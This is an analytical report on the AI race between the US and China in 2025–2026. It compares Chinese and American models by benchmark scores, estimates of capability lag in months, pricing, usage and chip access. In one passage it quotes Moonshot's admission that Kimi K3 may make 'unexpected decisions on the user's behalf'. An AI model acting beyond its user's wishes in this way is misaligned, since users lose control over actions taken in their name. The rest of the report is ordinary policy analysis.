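# Is China Changing the Balance of the AI Race? Capability, Price and Use in 2025–2026

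## What is being compared, and what would count as a shift

Most of the companies that build leading general-purpose AI models are American or Chinese. The American companies have held the overall lead, but in 2025 and 2026 Chinese companies released a series of models that came close to it, usually at lower prices and often available for anyone to download. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (July 2026) put China a few months behind the United States, down from as much as five years. Whether this changes the balance between the two countries depends on what one compares.

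### Models, tokens and tests

The products compared are mostly large language models, programs that generate text and computer code by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a word or a meaningful part of one, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a research paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. Developers charge by the token, and most counts of use are counts of tokens.

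A model's abilities are stored in its parameters, or weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies often announce the total, but many models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek's R1 had 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion were active on each pass, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). This design, known as mixture-of-experts, makes a large model cheaper to run, so the total parameter count is only a rough guide to cost.

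Pre-training, the first large training run on general data, gives a model its basic abilities and takes a great deal of computing power, mostly from advanced chips. Post-training then refines particular skills. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, relied on this distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A new version of a model doesn't prove that a laboratory had the chips for a new pre-training run. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 used the same pre-trained base as GLM-5.2 and improved through post-training alone. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps most in post-training.

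In Luong's comparison of 2025 models, which uses only public data, the American company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, and China's Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10^25 to train Qwen3-Max. xAI therefore used about 33 times as much compute.

Testers rank models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Some, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, combine many tests into one score. Others, such as Arena, ask people to choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them. A held-out benchmark keeps its questions private so that developers can't train models on them. The frontier is the highest ability that any publicly released model has reached so far, so it excludes models that laboratories have built but not released.

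The last distinction is between closed and open-weight models. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer, or to a host the developer approves, and never hold the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that when Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, users gained the right to modify the model and run it on their own machines. Luong notes that most models people call "open" are open only in this sense, since their training data and code stay private. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot has a commercial reason to give away an expensive product, because free weights could spread K3 far beyond the company's own computing infrastructure. That is very useful to a company short of chips, since other people supply the machines.

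### The developers

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among three companies: OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. It also lists Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI as American model makers, and contrasts these few companies with dozens of Chinese ones.

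Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is a spin-off from Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List of foreign firms under trade restrictions. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, a public library of open models. MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, focuses on coding and on agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes Seedance, one of the most capable video generators.

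China has so many developers that its position does not depend on any one of them. DeepSeek drew the attention in January 2025 and Moonshot in July 2026. Between those dates, Chris McGuire, one of three specialists who contributed to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), judged that the gap among Chinese laboratories had become much narrower than the gap between China and the United States. The fair comparison at any date is between the best American model and the best Chinese one, whoever made them.

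### What China's government and laboratories say they want

In July 2017, before language models had become consumer products, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan for AI up to 2030, which is available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Its goals were for Chinese AI to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020, for some technologies to lead the world by 2025, and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, among other things.

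The council set targets for the size of the core AI industry at each step, with more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Outsiders can check those figures, but the plan gives no test for "world-leading", so nobody can use it to determine whether China has reached that goal. The size of an industry is also a poor measure of the quality of its models.

China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 emphasizes adoption. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) says that smart devices and AI agents should pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and that by 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". It does not name an American model to overtake or a capability to reach. It does make detailed commitments to open-source AI, and even encourages universities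 to give students course credit for contributions. A follow-up policy on manufacturing, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, raised the goal to a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

The five-year plan for 2026–2030, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026, brings the two strands together. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights its promise of "extraordinary measures" to support technological leadership. The text in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* commits the government to developing high-performance AI chips, studying the feasibility of very large computing clusters and "actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

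Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who took part in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), translates that last phrase as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Luong argues that the Chinese term covers any broadly capable AI, without comparing it to human minds. Reports that Beijing is racing to AGI may therefore depend on how the phrase is translated. The growth of official interest is harder to dispute. Martin Chorzempa, an economist in the same forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, against six in the previous one. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at a Georgetown University research centre, found the new plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

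The laboratories are more direct. In its April 2026 announcement of V4, DeepSeek (2026) named AGI as its "ultimate goal" and described the model as "rivaling the world's top closed-source models", though, as McGuire pointed out, its technical paper put V4 roughly three to six months behind the leaders. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) is subtitled "Open Frontier Intelligence" but acknowledges that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) describes K3 as "close to" the leading closed models. Government plans set out goals, and launch announcements are advertising even when they contain honest concessions, so evidence of achievement has to come from people who neither made the model nor sell it.

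### The main releases

The dates below come from the developers' announcements, The Korea Times article *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, and the Reuters story *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published in The Business Times.

- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, which costs less than comparable American models.
- July 2025: Moonshot releases Kimi K2.
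- April 2026: DeepSeek previews V4 and publishes the weights. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters.
- June 2026: Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 with open weights.
- July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16 and publishes the weights on July 27.
- August 2026: Z.ai announces GLM-5.3. It holds the weights back for two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then releases them.
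- November 2026: Z.ai misses the planned date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and releases GLM-5.4, built on an existing model. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations estimates that Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027.

### Four questions with separate answers

"Is China changing the balance?" combines four questions: whether Chinese models have reached the frontier, whether they win on price, whether they win on use, and whether their makers can keep pace. The answers can differ. R1 and K3 were both close to the frontier when they came out, but R1 was cheap, while K3, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, "was not priced as a discount substitute". We can't infer a model's price from its country of origin or its popularity from its test scores.

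A Chinese model would reach the frontier if independent testers found that it scored highest across a broad range of tests, including held-out ones. The balance would have shifted only if Chinese models also stayed at or near the top when the next American models arrived. A capability lag that shrank over several releases in a row would be a smaller shift in the same direction.

First place on one leaderboard is much weaker evidence. In July 2026 developers in Arena's blind tests preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) said that China "appears to be rapidly erasing America's lead". Moonshot's own table of results was more mixed. K3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming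 jobs, with 42 points against 35 and 39. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, it trailed both, with 1,668 against 1,760 and 1,748. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July but ninth by September, after new American releases. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, also raised the worry at the time that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical work.

**Winning on price.** The relevant price is the cost per solved task, or what a customer pays to get a job done correctly. A shift would be a Chinese model that does the same jobs to the same standard for clearly less, at a price its developer can offer to anyone who asks. A low price per token is not enough, because a model that uses more tokens on a job loses part of that advantage. Moonshot charges half as much for K3's output tokens as OpenAI does for GPT-5.6 Sol's, but The Decoder reported that the average cost of a task on the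 Artificial Analysis index was $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for Sol, a saving of about a tenth.

Two further cases fall short of a shift. The first is a low price that few customers can get. DeepSeek admitted in April that it lacked the chips to serve V4-Pro to most customers. The second is a subsidised price. Luong reports that Beijing pays part of the cost of access for some users. Customers have no reason to mind, but a subsidised price is poor evidence that Chinese technology is cheaper to run.

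Michael Horowitz, another contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, thinks the contest over use matters most, because cheap, adaptable models spread easily even when they are second best. Evidence of a shift would be Chinese models taking a larger share of both the tokens used and the money spent on a platform. The gain should last for months, appear on more than one platform and come from customers who were free to buy American models.

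The popular figures mostly fail that test. People have built more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face from Alibaba's Qwen, but that count doesn't show how many people use them. Within a year of their release, the phone maker Xiaomi's MiMo models accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That figure does measure use, but only on one marketplace, and in tokens rather than spending. Success for AI Plus would not be enough to show a shift either. If nine in ten Chinese devices and services ran on AI by 2030, China would have spread the technology at home, but foreign customers might not have switched to Chinese models.

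**Keeping pace.** The fourth question, whether Chinese models will keep pace, depends heavily on chips. Chan told VOA that "the real benchmark going forward" will be how well Chinese models perform when developers train them entirely on Chinese chips. A shift would be a frontier model trained this way, followed by a second on a normal schedule. V4 does not qualify. DeepSeek adapted it so the finished model runs on Huawei's chips, but American officials assert that the company trained it on smuggled Nvidia chips. LongCat 2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan, comes closer, because Meituan trained it without Nvidia hardware. But Gul's evidence for its quality is its place in OpenRouter's top three, which measures how much a model is used.

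The release schedule is also worth watching. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, and it expects the six-month interval to stretch to a year or more if new American rules cut off its overseas computing entirely. One late flagship would prove little, but if the interval doubled at several Chinese laboratories while American companies kept their usual pace, that would also be a shift, in the Americans' favour. Triolo expects 2027 to be the "critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

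## Measuring how many months behind Chinese models are

A claim that China is "seven months behind" means that a Chinese model reached some level of ability seven months after an American model did. This delay is called the capability lag. Estimates of the lag for Chinese models from spring and early summer 2026 range from two months to a year. The people making these estimates mostly agree on how a model scored on a given test, but they disagree on which tests to count and how to turn scores into dates.

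### How test scores become months

The US government's estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The longest independent series comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Both combine results from many benchmarks to score models on one scale. For each country, they plot by release date only the models that scored higher than every earlier model from that country, which gives a line that rises over time. The lag is the number of months between the release of the best Chinese model and the point when the American line reached the same score.

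The single scale is the difficult part, because no model takes every test and the older tests become too easy. CAISI uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for measuring students and exam questions together. CAISI (2026) treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question, and gives the chance that a model solves a task as

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 95% of the time when its ability is three units above.

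CAISI can't observe θ or δ directly, so it estimates them by finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit a grid of which models solved which tasks. The fit rates a task as harder if only strong models solve it, and a model as stronger if it solves hard tasks. Because CAISI fits all the models together, it can compare two that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they took.

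CAISI reports each ability as an Elo score, a type of rating best known from chess. On CAISI's scale, a model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a given task, and a 200-point lead means about three times the odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, worked through

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains. It then fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. V4 came out at 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, at 1260. The difference is 460 points, so the ratio of their odds is

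10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

On a task that V4 solves half the time, V4's odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. On a harder task that V4 solves only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time. On an easy task that V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 99% of the time, and a user might not notice the difference.

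CAISI estimated the lag in months by finding the American model that had performed about as well as V4. That was GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, eight and a half months before DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026. CAISI gives the lag as about eight months. V4's score has a margin of error of 28 points. The American frontier rose by roughly 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an average of 54 a month, so that margin equals only about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests can change the estimate by much more than that.

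These are the scores behind the result, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
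| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Elo score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

These percentages don't yield the factor of 14. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 4.5 times V4's on PortBench and only 1.5 times on SWE-Bench Verified. This is probably because each percentage mixes easy and hard tasks. Tasks that both models always solve, or always fail, bring the two percentages closer together without showing which model is stronger. The formula compares the models at a fixed difficulty, so it gives a larger gap.

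The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything. This fits V4 poorly, because V4 matches GPT-5.5 on one of the mathematics tests but is far behind it on abstract reasoning. The figure of "fourteen times the odds" is therefore an average over very different kinds of work.

### Held-out tests and public ones

V4 is within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, which are public, but trails by more than 30 points on the two held-out tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. A model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases check whether the new version works. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI used its "semi-private" questions, which a few outside parties may have seen.

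The table isn't proof that DeepSeek trained V4 on the public questions. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so a three-point gap is about one problem, and most models score above 90% on it, which leaves little room to tell them apart. The hacking benchmark is also public, and V4 still scored 32% on it against GPT-5.5's 71%, although CAISI estimated V4's score from a subset of the tasks. V4 was weakest on unfamiliar puzzles and long tasks with software tools, and some of those tests happened to be private.

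Comparing many models on both kinds of test gives better evidence. Before GLM-5.2 came out, Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found Chinese models about four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* (June 2026). Ihle suspects that Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", perhaps without meaning to.

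DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months fits the public range. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical paper, bases the estimate on standard reasoning benchmarks. V4 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, released in November and December 2025, and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February and March 2026. For agents, DeepSeek described V4 as slightly worse than the leading closed models, and its internal evaluation placed V4 above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI judged that DeepSeek's published scores, taken alone, would put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. DeepSeek therefore estimated a larger gap than its published scores suggested. The estimates of three to six months and of eight months can both be honest, because they rest on different tests.

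GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, repeated the pattern on some private tests but not all. It was about seven months behind on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and a year behind on SimpleBench, a common-sense test full of trick questions. But it beat GPT-5.5, which was two months old, on an office-work exam that Artificial Analysis published on June 19. Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 for that exam, because it had announced the model six days earlier. Ihle took the mixed results to mean that America's lead was holding steady rather than widening, as some people had expected.

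### CAISI's other evaluations

CAISI did not estimate the lag in months in its 2025 reports. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was only modestly better than V3.1. K2 Thinking scored 93% on the SMT mathematics test, compared with 92% for GPT-5. On SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real software problems, it scored 56%, compared with 63% for GPT-5 and 67% for Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 was more than five months older than K2 Thinking, so on that test K2 Thinking was more than five months behind.

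CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2. The lag seems to have shrunk from eight months to six in the two months since the V4 report.

GLM-5.2 made no visible progress on PortBench, the held-out software test. It scored 42%, against 44% for V4, and each figure has a margin of error of about five points. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it was well below even Opus 4.6, which scored 60%.

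The July report also leaves out ARC-AGI-2, where V4 had one of its worst results, and adds a new hacking test called ExploitBench. Some of the two-month improvement may come from these changes. GLM-5.2 scored higher than V4 on the older hacking test, 39% against 32%, so it is probably a better model, but I would not treat the two lags as points on one trend.

### Epoch AI's series

Epoch AI uses its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than 50 benchmarks, including scores that developers report themselves. GPT-5 scores 150 on it. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI calculated the lag for every day since 2023. For each day, it took the best Chinese model so far and measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024,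 just as a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

The measured lag is sensitive to Epoch's one-point rule. At the end of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 models led the Chinese field with a score of about 145.3. OpenAI's o3, on sale since April 16, 2025, had 146.8. Under Epoch's rule no Chinese model had matched o3, so by mid-December the lag was eight months. If Epoch had counted scores within two points as equal, Qwen3 would have matched o3 and the lag would have been almost two months shorter. Qwen3 missed the one-point cutoff by about half a point, far less than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2.

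Epoch AI's better-known figure of four months is instead the lag of the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, behind the best models of any kind from January to late May 2026. Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. A model could therefore count as caught up even with a lower score, provided the difference wasn't statistically significant. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

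The average gap in that period was 8 points. Epoch AI has also found that the frontier rose 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the strict figure than to the generous one.

The seven-month and four-month figures use different rules and different groups of models, so the drop from one to the other does not show that China is catching up. The proper comparison for the four-month figure is Epoch AI's earlier figure for open-weight models, which was three months for January 2023 to October 2025. On that measure the gap grew slightly.

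Epoch AI, using a different set of tests, supports CAISI's assessment of V4. Its June 2026 table lists V4 Pro at 149.7 and GPT-5 at 150.0.

### Choices that move the answer

People who agree on how capable a model is can still disagree on how many months behind it is, because they count from different dates. V4 was about equal to GPT-5, so CAISI counted from GPT-5's release and got eight months. Epoch's rule for countries counts from the day the American leader moved clearly ahead. By Epoch's June scores, the leading American model stayed within a point of V4's level until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. Counting from that day gives V4 a lag of just over five months. The choice of starting date alone could therefore account for about three months of the disagreement about V4.

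The lag also depends on when it is measured. CAISI measures it at release, when a Chinese model's lag is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a Chinese laboratory releases something better. V4 was eight and a half months behind in April 2026 and 16 months behind by December. Epoch's daily averages include these waiting periods, so they tend to be longer than lags at release. The lag at release is the better measure of how fast Chinese laboratories can copy an advance, while the current lag is more useful to a company choosing a model.

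Another choice is whether to measure the best Chinese model or the best open-weight model. So far this has made little difference, because Chinese laboratories publish the weights of most of their best models. In Epoch's June table, the top Chinese model, Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max, scored 153.2, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 152.7. The two measures would differ more if Chinese companies began to keep their best models closed, or if an American company released a leading open-weight model.

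Unreleased models can change the answer by several months. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. China's lag at the end of 2025 was about 12 months counted from the announcement, or eight counted from the release. Epoch warns that its open-weight figures may understate the gap because the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, but only by counting from public release and leaving out Anthropic's Mythos models. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, which scored 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, against 81% for GPT-5.5 and 75% for GLM-5.2. Chinese laboratories also hold models back, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3's weights, so counting from public release at least treats both sides the same way.

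The gap in points can widen while the gap in months stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one day before DeepSeek released V4. V4 was 199 points behind Opus 4.6, which came out in February, and 460 points behind GPT-5.5. The lag in months was the same in both comparisons, because it depends only on when American models passed V4's level. News of a widening gap may mean only that an American company has just released a model.

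### Objections to CAISI

The most obvious objection is that PortBench's tasks are private, so nobody outside CAISI can check them for mistakes. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. It ran V4 on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and to rule out errors it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2 it used a prompt Z.ai had written for mathematics tests, which raised the scores by 5–10%. These steps make an unfair setup less likely, though readers still have to trust CAISI about PortBench itself. V4 was just as far behind on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an outside foundation.

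CAISI's weighting is harder to defend. It gave each of its five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test in the V4 report, so it could count for as much as all three mathematics tests together. Giving most of the weight to science and mathematics would produce a much shorter lag from the same results. Equal weights are simple and hard to manipulate, but they don't reflect what people use models for. In May, CAISI promised a fuller account of its method, and the July report added some detail on how it fits its trend lines.

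In SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to measure all historical models on a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Item response theory deals with part of this problem, since CAISI's fit includes older tests that connect old models to new ones. But it can't help if the kind of ability that matters has since changed.

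Two details of the setup may favour American models. For the July capability tests, CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so it measured versions that ordinary customers can't use. It also capped the tokens a model could use on each long task. Chinese models tend to use more tokens, so they may reach the cap sooner. CAISI reasonably wanted to measure the most each model could do and to hold the budgets equal, but customers could see different results.

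CAISI has a reason to find a large American lead. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When it published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". However, some of CAISI's findings favor Chinese models. It found V4 cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests, and called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. It also left ARC-AGI-2 out of the July report, although V4 had done especially badly on that test. The best outside check is Ihle's estimate, from a Norwegian institute, of eight to ten months on private tests, which is no smaller than CAISI's eight.

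The Council on Foreign Relations specialists reached a similar view of V4 based on DeepSeek's admissions. They thought V4 was consistent with an American lead of about seven months, saw no evidence that the gap was shrinking, and suggested that it might be widening.

### The position in late 2026

CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment eight days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so its estimate of a six-month gap can't describe the end of the year. The best American models have also improved quickly since then. GPT-5.5 Pro led Epoch's index in June with 161 points, and in November Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. Epoch occasionally adjusts its scores slightly, but this is a rise of about 13 points in six and a half months, compared with an earlier trend of 14 points a year.

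Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch report for a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The figure appears to come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a page on Epoch's site that covers only hacking. Barry found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index and stood where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. A model's gap in general ability can be larger or smaller than its gap in hacking.

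The same article mentions a forecast that the gap could reach nine months if American companies succeed in blocking distillation and Chinese laboratories lose access to rented chips. It also cites a September estimate from Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Whether the lag reaches nine months depends largely on release dates, and Z.ai has already missed the date it set for GLM-5.5.

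## Checking leaderboards and a laboratory's own scores

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. The same month, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported that the gap between the two countries' top models had "largely closed". Caixin took this from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The report said the gap "has effectively closed" and gave the American lead as 2.7%.

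### What a 2.7% lead means

Stanford HAI calculated the 2.7% gap from Arena's Elo-style scores, which are based on blind votes. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

On an Elo scale, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model depends only on the difference d between the two scores:

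p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When d is 39, 10^(−39/400) is about 0.80, so p is 1/1.80, or about 0.56. Leaving ties aside, voters would choose the American model's answer over the Chinese model's about 56% of the time.

A percentage lead in Elo scores is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, voters would still prefer Claude 56% of the time, but its lead would shrink to 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,400 points from every score, the lead would be 61%. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7% and compared this with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. The gap narrowed after 2023, but these figures can't show by how much because they are in different units.

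"Effectively closed" is also a generous description of the 39-point gap between the countries. On the same leaderboard, the best closed model led the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5, by 49 points, which means that voters would prefer it 57% of the time. Stanford HAI described that gap as having "reopened" because it had been only 7 points in August 2024. The gap between the countries had also been smaller in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 scored 1,400 against 1,405 for OpenAI's o1, so by the same standard it has reopened too.

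The 39-point Arena gap amounts to roughly five months of progress, since the top American score rose 98 points between February 2025 and March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. This is a rough estimate because the rise was not steady. A Chinese model can win 44% of votes and still be about five months behind.

Voters probably also separate strong models less sharply than CAISI's tests do. Someone who asks for a recipe may get two good answers and choose almost at random, which pulls the win rate toward 50%. CAISI's tests include tasks that only the strongest models can solve. In March, DeepSeek's best model trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 79 points on Arena. DeepSeek's newer V4 trailed the same Claude model by 199 points on CAISI's scale, which measures the odds of solving a task rather than winning a vote.

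### What Moonshot reported about Kimi K3

Kimi K3 set off the year's loudest claims that China had caught up. When Moonshot released the model in July, it published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 30 wins for K3 against Claude Opus 4.8, 19 against GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 against Claude Fable 5.

A count of wins gives a narrow win the same weight as a heavy defeat. K3 beat Sol on this count, but Moonshot itself said that K3 trailed Sol overall. The count also depends on which tests a company chooses. Of Moonshot's 35 tests, 12 covered vision, 12 covered agents and only three covered reasoning and knowledge. scaling01 found no tests of long documents, biology, chemistry or hacking among them, and no serious mathematics.

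Test conditions also differed. Models do long tasks inside a harness, the software that runs their commands and passes them files. The same model can score differently in different harnesses. Moonshot AI ran K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code, on several coding tests, and took many of the rival scores from public leaderboards. For DeepSWE, a software engineering test, a footnote gives K3's score in the official leaderboard's harness, 67.3, which is the figure to compare with the other models' scores.

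K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 points to 35 on SWE Marathon, also under unusual conditions. Moonshot had recalibrated some of the tasks for the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Another model also took over from Fable 5 on 35% of the tasks. This was probably the older Opus 4.8, since Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5 as running "with Opus 4.8 fallback". Customers would get the same fallbacks, so 35 points is a fair score for the product Anthropic sells but probably too low for Fable 5 itself.

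Moonshot disclosed all of this in its footnotes, and not every choice favored K3. On Terminal-Bench, for example, it reported the best score from any harness for most rival models. It also acknowledged weaknesses that no benchmark in its table measures. It said K3 may make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" and that there was "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and both Fable 5 and Sol.

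### What outside testers found in July

The outside results were also strong. On July 17 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 at 60 and Sol at 59 and just ahead of Opus 4.8 at 56. K3 came first on a test of automating office software. It answered 46% of factual questions correctly, up from 33% for the earlier Kimi K2.6. But its hallucination rate, which measures how readily a model makes up an answer, rose from 39% to 51%.

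K3's preliminary score in Arena's front-end coding ranking was 1,679, and it led in six of seven kinds of front-end work, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. It tied with Sol in Arena's general text ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened with the claim that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone", and a few paragraphs later cited CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek was eight months behind. K3 was newer and better than DeepSeek's V4, so the lag could have shrunk, but the front-end result covers only one part of programming.

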